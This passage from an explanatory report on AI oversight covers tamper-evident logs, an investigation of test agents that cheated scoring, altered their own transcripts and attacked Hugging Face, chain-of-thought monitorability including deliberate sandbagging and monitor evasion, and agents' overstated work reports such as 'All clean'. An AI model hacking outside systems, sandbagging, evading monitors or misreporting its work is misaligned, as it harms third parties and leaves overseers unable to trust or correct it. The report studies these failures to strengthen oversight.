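Someone other than the log's owner must therefore hold a copy of a recent hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues group the entries into batches and publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. With batches of 100, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, so publishing hashes for the 2 million tool calls in SWE-chat would cost about $46. Recording each entry adds about 48 millionths of a second. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. A company that audits its own agents can keep the hash chain on storage that prevents saved data from being changed.

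In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different readers, with no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the software works as designed, because the mathematics already implies that such changes alter the hashes.

The hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the recorder had written "all found" in the first place, the hashes would have been 19, 72, 36 and 18 from the start, and every check would have passed. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an intruder controls the machine, the system can protect the earlier history but cannot guarantee that new entries are true. They also don't try to guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. An unbroken chain shows that nobody has removed an entry since its hash went to an outside party, but the agent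 may have taken actions that never produced an entry.

### Transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outsiders who spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research.

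METR's two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain-of-thought. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, METR could follow an idea from one agent to the next. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 joined the attack, which grew out of a joint effort to cheat the test's scoring. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

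METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Agents also obtained administrator access to the package store, but the investigators could not say whether or how the agents used it.

### What changed with more transcripts

OpenAI supplied the records in stages, so the investigation also shows how conclusions depend on coverage.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage | What METR could conclude |
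|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of activity | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of message-board activity | Which agents started and directed the joint projects, and in what order |

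OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. It then invited the investigators back to see a fuller set, which included every transcript from the test's two main models that mentioned the board's location.

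This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them and another six to an agent in the set, leaving one with no known author. The method worked because the board was a separate record that did not depend on which transcripts OpenAI had selected. It could not measure coverage of anything that left no trace on the board, such as files that agents exchanged through outside services, although METR thinks these channels carried little of the relevant communication.

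With the fuller set, the investigators corrected some misreadings. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the joint projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator whose assignments had spread so widely. They also learned that agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries, all small and obvious as far as METR could tell.

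Even the final set had gaps. Some transcripts stopped early. Others lost a section when the agent's working environment reverted to an earlier state, which also erased the agent's memory of that section. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it could not remember sending them. Another had started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

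### What a missing entry is worth

The more actions the records cover, the more an overseer can conclude from not finding something in them. Suppose the records contain a share *c* of all actions and the gaps fall at random. An action taken once would be missing from the records with probability 1 − *c*, while an action never taken would certainly be missing. Not finding an action therefore multiplies the odds that it never happened by 1/(1 − *c*), which is about 1.4 at 30 per cent coverage and 10 at 90 per cent.

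METR found a few agents that briefly considered telling a human about the hacking, but none that tried. If an agent had sent one warning, the earlier set of transcripts, with 30 per cent coverage, would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing it, compared with about 10 per cent for the final set. The earlier set's chance of missing it may have been even higher, because OpenAI had selected those transcripts for signs of intrusion, and an agent that stayed out of the attack was presumably less likely to be included.

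The calculation fails if the agent can choose what goes unrecorded. A log that contains 99 per cent of an agent's actions is no evidence that the agent didn't take a particular action if it could have made sure that action fell in the missing 1 per cent. An overseer should therefore ask what causes the gaps as well as how large they are, because a random crash does much less harm than an unmonitored command line that the agent can choose to use.

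### Reading and ordering the records

The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so it was hard to tell which agent had acted first. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Errors were largest where clock readings were scarce. Recording the time of each action would have made this estimation unnecessary.

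Reading the transcripts was a bigger problem, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The investigators' agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

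The investigators got many of their findings from another model's account of the record. The number of agents in the attack, for example, comes from an AI classifier, so it is less certain than the number of transcripts that mention the board. The investigators checked samples by hand, but short extracts were hard to understand without the surrounding text.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The conclusions therefore don't cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May or their further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has acknowledged.

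### What investigators need from records

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and four colleagues recommend that developers keep logs "sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning model behaviours". Taylor also lists logging, incident response and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight research.

To reproduce an agent's behaviour, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, the documents and tool outputs it read, and the state of the environment, as well as a list of its actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues record much of this, including the versions of the agent's software and tools, the sources it consulted, and any approval a person gave. Storing these as separate fields also makes a long log easier to search. In one of their tests, a text search for actions that had triggered a safety rule returned about 76 irrelevant entries for each relevant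 one, while a search of the right field returned only relevant entries.

Vispute and Kadam suggest replaying an old case by giving a model the recorded tool outputs under a different prompt. An overseer of the database repair could add an instruction to verify every claim and see whether the agent still gave its assurance. But if the agent responded by listing the tables, the replay could return a result only if the original agent had also listed them.

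Investigators may also need access to the model itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations and interview staff. At OpenAI, investigators could interview researchers but could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because the company had deactivated that model after the incident. They could study what it had done but not test whether it would have acted differently if the task had been possible or the message board had been empty.

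Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions alone as a minimum for oversight, adequate where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Breaking into another company's servers is incriminating whatever the motive, but whether adding calls to a set-up routine is incriminating depends on the motive. At OpenAI, the investigators learned about motives mainly from the chain-of-thought in the transcripts. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such reasoning out of their log because its form varies between models and it raises privacy and intellectual property problems. An investigator with only their log could establish that an agent had joined the attack but would have to infer the reason.

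Records of actions may also become harder to read. Taylor and colleagues point out that today's systems store memories and communicate in text, but future ones might use formats that people cannot interpret. The Hugging Face agents wrote to each other in abbreviated English, which investigators could decipher with effort. If the agents had instead exchanged numbers taken from their internal activity, investigators with a complete and unaltered copy of the board might have learned only which agents were in contact and when.

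## Chain-of-thought as evidence of why a model acted

An execution trace of the database repair could look the same whether the agent wrongly assumed its edit would work or knew it had tested nothing. Only the chain-of-thought, the model's written reasoning, might show which happened.

For example, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model a cybersecurity question and told it that its developers would not deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of the subject. The model answered wrongly. A model that didn't know the answer might have done the same, but this model's reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

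A model that couldn't answer the question would hardly ever write that it was failing on purpose, so such a statement in its chain of thought is very strong evidence of deliberate failure. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence of innocence, because a model that fails on purpose may not mention it.

### Visibility, faithfulness, monitorability and controllability

Reasoning text can let an overseer down in several ways, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

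| Property | Question | How it might fail in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the overseer read the reasoning? | The harness didn't save it |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the behaviour? | The text discusses the order of the calls, but the model gave its assurance because training had rewarded confident endings |
| Monitorability | Can this reader detect this property of the behaviour? | The text shows that the agent tested nothing, but the reader overlooks it |
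| Controllability | Can the model shape the text on demand? | The agent knows that someone will read the text and writes what suits it |

Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. A monitor is a person or, more often, another AI model that reads an agent's record for signs of trouble. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor that can't read French can't detect anything in reasoning written in French, even if the reasoning is accurate. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly to mean how well anyone can tell what a system is doing from all the available evidence. In that sense, a model can remain monitorable through its actions even as its reasoning becomes less informative.

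Guan and colleagues argue that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness. To block harmful actions, an overseer needs text that predicts them, even if the text leaves out most of the computation behind them. That seems right for blocking, but if an overseer wants to know why an agent gave a false assurance in order to decide what to delegate next, they need to know whether the text is faithful.

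### Why hard tasks might force reasoning into the text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described models that think in human language as a unique opportunity for AI safety, though perhaps a fragile one. Much of the hope rests on an argument that models cannot do difficult things without writing their reasoning down:

1. Between one word and the next, a model can carry out only a limited number of computing steps in sequence.
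2. Some harmful tasks take more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.
3. The words it writes keep their ordinary meanings.
4. What it has to write includes something that gives the harm away.
5. The monitor recognises it.

Most of today's models have a limit on sequential steps because each word passes through a fixed number of layers. But the limit differs between models, and developers can raise it by changing the architecture.

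Many harmful acts fall well below the limit. A false claim of success, for example, takes no planning. In some tests, Guan and colleagues made a task impossible, for instance by having every tool fail, and checked whether the model admitted it. These were their only misconduct tests in which they found genuine cases that the reasoning did not reveal. The assurance about the missing tables was the same kind of act, so the argument offers that user little protection.

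The words in a chain of thought may not keep their ordinary meanings either. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts a model's text as readable only if the model starts from natural language, its developers don't expand what it can output or change how it interprets its own words, and training gives it little incentive to drift from ordinary language.

The written steps might also be innocent in themselves. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use the notebook to write down train times.

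The objection that gained the most ground in 2026 is that models increasingly solve hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) before fine-tuning could do more without written reasoning afterwards. If this trend continues, the argument will still hold for tasks that models can't solve without written reasoning, but there will be fewer and fewer of them.

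### Three kinds of test and one score

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations to measure how much a monitor can actually detect. They fall into three kinds.

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Suppose a model picks a certain option in a four-option question 25 per cent of the time, but 85 per cent of the time after a hint that a professor favours it. Out of every 100 answers given after the hint, 85 pick that option. Some of those 85 would have picked it anyway, and nobody can tell which, but the hint must account for at least 60 of them, or about 71 per cent. The monitor therefore gets the maximum sensitivity score if it attributes at least 71 per cent of these answers to the hint.

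A process test uses problems with only a few known solution methods. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from how far it travels and how long it lives. A correct answer almost certainly requires one of three methods from relativity theory, so the monitor checks whether the reasoning uses one of them.

An outcome-property test uses behaviour that researchers can label from its results. If a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have subverted them, and the monitor should flag this.

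The basic score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share the monitor flags among cases with the property, and the true negative rate is the share it does not flag among cases without it. A monitor with 99 per cent on both scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. A coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The score does not depend on how common misconduct is, so it can compare models that misbehave at different rates.

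But an overseer also needs to know how common misconduct is. If 100 of 10,000 sessions involve misconduct, the monitor that scores 0.98 flags 99 of them and 99 sessions without misconduct, so half of its alarms are false.

The score also doesn't distinguish missed misconduct from false alarms. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of misconduct and clears 82 per cent of innocent sessions scores 0.81, and so does one that catches 82 per cent and clears 99 per cent. If the first monitor raises no alarm, the odds that the session was innocent rise 82-fold, compared with only 5.5-fold for the second.

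### Reasoning compared with actions alone

Guan and colleagues showed their monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, either the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything from each session. The monitor did significantly better with the reasoning alone than with the actions and answer alone. It generally did best with everything, but in a few of OpenAI's own training runs, something in the agent's final response misled it.

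Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. An overseer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but it would use more compute.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may find the reasoning of other OpenAI models easier to read. To check that their tests could detect a loss of monitorability, Guan and colleagues trained two models to write less revealing reasoning. Scores fell sharply for the model with broader training, but the model with narrower training scored lower on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran just a few of them could easily have missed the drop.

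Scores can also fall for unimportant reasons. During one training run, the sandbagging score dropped because the model had almost stopped sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which left mostly noise to measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later released most of the tests with a filter for such cases.

### Four tiers of access

A good monitoring score does not establish that the reasoning is faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often blur the two, partly because they study different material. They distinguish four tiers of access:

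- **Tier I:** the model's internal activity
- **Tier II:** the raw reasoning text
- **Tier III:** a processed version of that text, such as a provider's summary
- **Tier IV:** an explanation for the user

Each step away from the internal activity can lose information or add distortion. For example, a summary might omit the model's doubts and changes of mind and make the rest seem more coherent than it was. Many overseers get only a summary. Guan and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because only summaries of their reasoning were available.

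### A monitor that failed

Li and colleagues found some evidence that DeepSeek-14B's stated reasoning mattered to its answers when it looked for vulnerabilities in code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 cases for random signals.

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The models were given the code, reasoning, final answer and a reference answer. Their majority grade matched the human grade 42 per cent of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other much more closely than the jury agreed with either.

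In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, but both experts rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the string stop at the same null character. The jury had all the information it needed to find the mistake, so its failure to do so is not evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful.

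The jury's grades were somewhat informative. Across DeepSeek-14B and two other models, it marked 57 per cent of the analyses that people had judged correct as correct, and 14 per cent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The sample contained an unusually large share of cases where the monitor had been wrong, so the ratio might be higher on ordinary cases.

### A monitor that succeeded without showing faithfulness

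In the hint study, the same model answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For example, without the note it correctly answered that a passage by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimages, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the professor endorsed that option.

In all 22 selected cases, a monitor given the reasoning and the correct answers correctly identified whether the hint had changed the model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer would also have classified all 22 correctly, so the result does not show that the reasoning helped.

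About 73 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but mentioning a hint does not show how it influenced the answer. Seven attempts to trace that influence inside the model failed to isolate a compact mechanism. The monitor's perfect result is not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, though it may have been.

### Stating which links the evidence supports

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about reasoning text should attach a licensing statement. The statement lists the property claimed, the tier and text examined, and every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict that the claim depends on, with each link marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence licenses a conclusion only if it supports every necessary link. The conclusion is conditional if any of those links is assumed, and can't be drawn if any is unsupported.

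One example is a university that audits an AI tutor for deference to authority. Based on the hint study, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by authority in cases like those tested, but it could not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answers.

Suppose the database agent had written in its chain of thought that the new calls run before the indexers, so the tables would be there. The user could fairly say that this text describes an honest mistake. But the user could conclude that the agent made an honest mistake only by assuming that the text reflects the computation behind the agent's assurance.

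### Low controllability in March 2026

A model that can shape its reasoning on demand could make an unfaithful chain of thought look reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that current models were bad at this. The researchers tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Compliance with these instructions ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent.

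Larger models complied more often, but models complied less often when they reasoned for longer or had more training after the initial stage. In one small open model, compliance fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI acknowledged that following arbitrary instructions is only a proxy for evading a monitor. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) later found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that scores for following such instructions combine different abilities, only some of which are associated with lower monitorability.

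### GPT-6 Astra in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, contains much less reassuring figures, which Mowshowitz quotes. When its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are words or word fragments), Astra followed instructions about that reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

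Astra's reasoning also contained less incriminating information in OpenAI's standard tests. When Astra knew it was being monitored, it sometimes evaded monitors that could read only its reasoning. It could also sandbag covertly when researchers told it to, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably.

AISI estimated how long a maths problem Astra could solve without written reasoning, measured by the time a human would need. Mowshowitz reads the result as about 30 minutes, and would have expected 5 to 9 minutes given Astra's general ability. AISI cautioned that the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. AISI also couldn't complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when it works as an agent.

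A decline of this kind weakens a monitor's silence as evidence of innocence more than it weakens an alarm as evidence of misconduct. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent sessions, and the share of misconduct it catches falls from 90 to 60 per cent. An alarm then multiplies the odds of misconduct by 60 instead of 90, while silence multiplies the odds of innocence by only 2.5 instead of about 10.

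### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI and its critics agree that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning. They disagree about why, and about how much protection remains.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded in the essay *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on the reasoning or changes to the architecture. He also described Astra as more aligned than OpenAI's earlier models.

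OpenAI argues in its defence that its working monitors read actions as well as reasoning and still perform reliably. Researchers also had Astra solve a secret maths problem alongside its assigned task, and a monitor that could see the full record always noticed. OpenAI inferred that Astra can probably evade monitors only when the misconduct requires no written reasoning. Its system card treats the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer.

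Critics focused first on the architecture. The day before the release, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that a newly reported technique called recurrent depth could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Recurrent depth passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes its next word. Mowshowitz notes that Astra uses only a small amount of it and that OpenAI considers the damage so far minimal.

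He accepts that gains in ability caused a large part of the decline, but he has other reasons to doubt that they explain all of it. The decline was steeper than earlier trends suggested, and it was concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. OpenAI's March study had also found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability, yet Astra's rose during training. He concludes that something else must have changed as well.

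His more serious complaint is that OpenAI relies on Astra's reasoning as key evidence that Astra is well aligned, yet reports in the same document that this reasoning has become less revealing. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described this as a general problem, in which models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Worse monitoring would make it harder to confirm that the models are safer.

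OpenAI did publish the decline. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to file this information with the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI's defence is strongest for harm that requires easily noticed actions, such as sabotaging a codebase, but it is weak for sandbagging, where the only action may be a wrong answer. An overseer trying to learn why a model failed a test therefore has good reason to agree with the critics about Astra, whatever caused the decline.

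### What drives the decline

Forecasts of whether chains of thought will stay monitorable depend on what erodes monitorability. If greater intelligence is enough to erode it, every developer will face the problem, but if particular choices about training or architecture are responsible, developers could in principle reverse them.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: what models can do without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write.

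These results show that better prediction of text erodes monitorability, as OpenAI had suggested, but that design and training also contribute, as its critics suspected. The finding on reinforcement learning also limits what an overseer can infer from two earlier, more comforting results: the tenfold fall in March, which came from one small model, and Guan and colleagues' finding of no lasting loss of monitorability in two OpenAI training runs. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

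On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar trends from its own tests of frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted this weakening in May. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) connects the trend to recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended, including the one during AISI's own testing.

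Since these properties can change greatly between model generations, an overseer should treat a monitoring score as evidence only about the model that produced it, and test each successor separately. draganover wants all the leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to what the finished models can do without writing out their reasoning, as OpenAI has done. That would give overseers at least some warning before a release.

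### Training a model to reveal more

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present the main evidence that developers can instead make reasoning more useful to monitors. Ordinary training shapes reasoning text to help the model produce a good answer, so any information a monitor might need remains only by chance. Their method adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it.

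For each prompt, the model writes several reasoning texts, each followed by an output. The method compares how probable an output is after its own text with its average probability after all of them. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others, the average is 0.3. The reward is then the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3, or about 0.98, divided by the output's length. If the output were equally probable after every text, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict it.

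The training concentrates on the least informative texts. It also penalises the model if a given text starts to lead to different outputs than before, which discourages it from giving familiar words private meanings. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to write shorter reasoning. An AI judge rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of science questions, the shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42 and 24 per cent of the loss.

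A harder experiment used a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the reported detection rates.

| Model | Cheating flagged | Other solutions flagged | Ratio of an alarm, for cheating | Ratio of silence, for no cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
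| After training without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| After the full training | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The full training made the monitor's flags, which had been useless, fairly informative. Extra length explains little of the gain, since when Anwar and colleagues trained a model only to write reasoning of similar length, the monitor flagged just 3.9 per cent of its cheating. But even with the full training, the monitor missed more than 60 per cent of the cheating, so the absence of a flag remained weak evidence that the model had not cheated.

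The method does not guarantee better evidence about any particular question. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper that Anwar also led, divides the information that reasoning carries about an output into information about the property the monitor is looking for and information about everything else. Training could increase only the second kind, for example by making the reasoning more informative about the names of a program's variables but not about whether the program cheats. In the experiments, however, monitors generally became more accurate as the total information increased.

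A score can also improve because the model's reasoning reveals more of what it was already doing, or because the model switches to a different behaviour with more informative reasoning. Both changes help the overseer, but only the first helps explain the original behaviour.

Anwar and colleagues' proposal also partly conflicts with current caution about training. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish reasoning text directly, in case models learn to write what graders want to see. It has disclosed that it accidentally did so with several models and found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

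The new method also acts directly on the reasoning, but it rewards reasoning for being informative and does not judge whether the content is acceptable. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to selectively conceal its reasoning. They found no meaningful increase in controllability on the science questions after accounting for length.

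The models in these two experiments were much less capable than Astra, which can do far more without writing out its reasoning. Before relying on the method for a model like Astra, an overseer would want evidence that it works on tasks the model can complete with no written reasoning, such as giving the assurance about the database tables.

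## Explanations and work reports written for the overseer

A model's chain-of-thought may help it do the task, but the model writes work reports and explanations only for whoever will judge the result. Work reports are the easiest format to misrepresent because the model can fabricate events as easily as it reports real ones, select which events to mention, and choose how to frame them. If nobody checks the report, *f*, the chance that a failure passes for a success, can approach 1, and a favourable report then hardly changes the odds that the task succeeded.

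Overseers still need reports, because a log of dozens of commands does not show what the commands were for or which result matters. A report can explain both in a few lines and give the overseer specific claims to check against the other records. The assurance about the missing tables was wrong, but it was specific enough that a restart disproved it.

### How much of the work a report covers

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. They split each message into claims and matched each claim to at most one logged action. Omission, the share of logged actions that no claim refers to, averaged 90.6 per cent.

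Their second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. A language model read only the report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, editing or running a command. The researchers scored this list against the real log from 0 to 1, penalizing both missing and invented actions, and the average score was 0.20.

Even faultless reports would score poorly on these measures, because each claim can match at most one action. "I updated all the tests" counts as a reference to one action, however many edits it summarizes. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, which could match at most 7 per cent or so of those actions. A reader who correctly inferred four of the 59 actions and nothing else would have a recoverability score of only 0.13.

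The scores therefore mostly reflect how much the reports compress the logs, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports must be shorter than logs. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an overseer can't treat a thin report as a sign that the work went badly.

### Drift toward the plan

The researchers also tested whether reports resembled the agent's stated plan more than its actions. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but actually reads it, edits it twice and stops. If the report describes reading, editing and testing, all three steps appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log. The score is 3/3 minus 2/3, or 1/3, which means the report matches the plan more closely than the log.

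The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But they favoured it more the further the agent had departed from it, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation may come from the measures themselves, because a log with few kinds of action will tend to lack both planned steps and steps that almost any report mentions. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, but does not rule out this explanation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent. An overseer who sees that the plan and the log differ could still start by checking what the report says about the abandoned steps.

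The researchers also had a language model judge whether the log supported the claims that simple matching rules could not classify, but this measure failed validation. When they judged 99 of these claims by hand, they agreed with the model only 56 per cent of the time. The model accepted 29 of the 36 claims that the researchers accepted, but also 37 of the 63 that they rejected, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims were unsupported. One claim they rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

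### Real checks that show less than the report claims

Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then conceded the point. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven subtypes within four categories. The categories' shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
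|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after the agent had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of an older version |

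These shares cover only problems that users noticed and agents admitted. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 per cent), and two or more in 100 of those.

In one of the disputed cases, a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode was hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it in isolation, with a mock client in place of the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried again, and the plugin still hung.

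The test did pass, but it had not involved OpenCode's actual services. If the fault lay in how the plugin worked with those services, the test would have passed whether or not the agent had fixed it. The pass was good evidence that the plugin could initialise with a mock client, but almost no evidence that it would start in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have described the limited test and said that startup in OpenCode still needed checking.

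In another case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and bad formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line said that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. The agent's filter would have hidden those problems, so the line was evidence that Biome had run, not that the code was clean. A signed receipt for the filtered command would have been valid even though the agent's report was unsupported.

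### Checking reports against the log

Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra identify the claims in a report and compare each with the records that preceded it. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published rates.

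| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Ratio of a flag, for an unfaithful claim | 39 | 14 |
| Ratio of no flag, for a faithful claim | 7.5 | 2.4 |

The rates imply that about 79 per cent of the claims were faithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, about 97 per cent were faithful.

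FaithDetector did far better than the check that failed in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model in that study judged only the claims that simple rules couldn't match. Yang and colleagues also tested FaithDetector against annotations they had produced themselves, and they acknowledge that the detector and the annotations may share errors. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

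### Which omissions mislead

A summary is meant to leave things out, and most of what reports omit doesn't matter to the reader. A user loses nothing by not learning that the agent opened fifteen files before it found the right one. An overseer who wants all 59 actions can read the log, and a longer report might persuade readers without being any more accurate.

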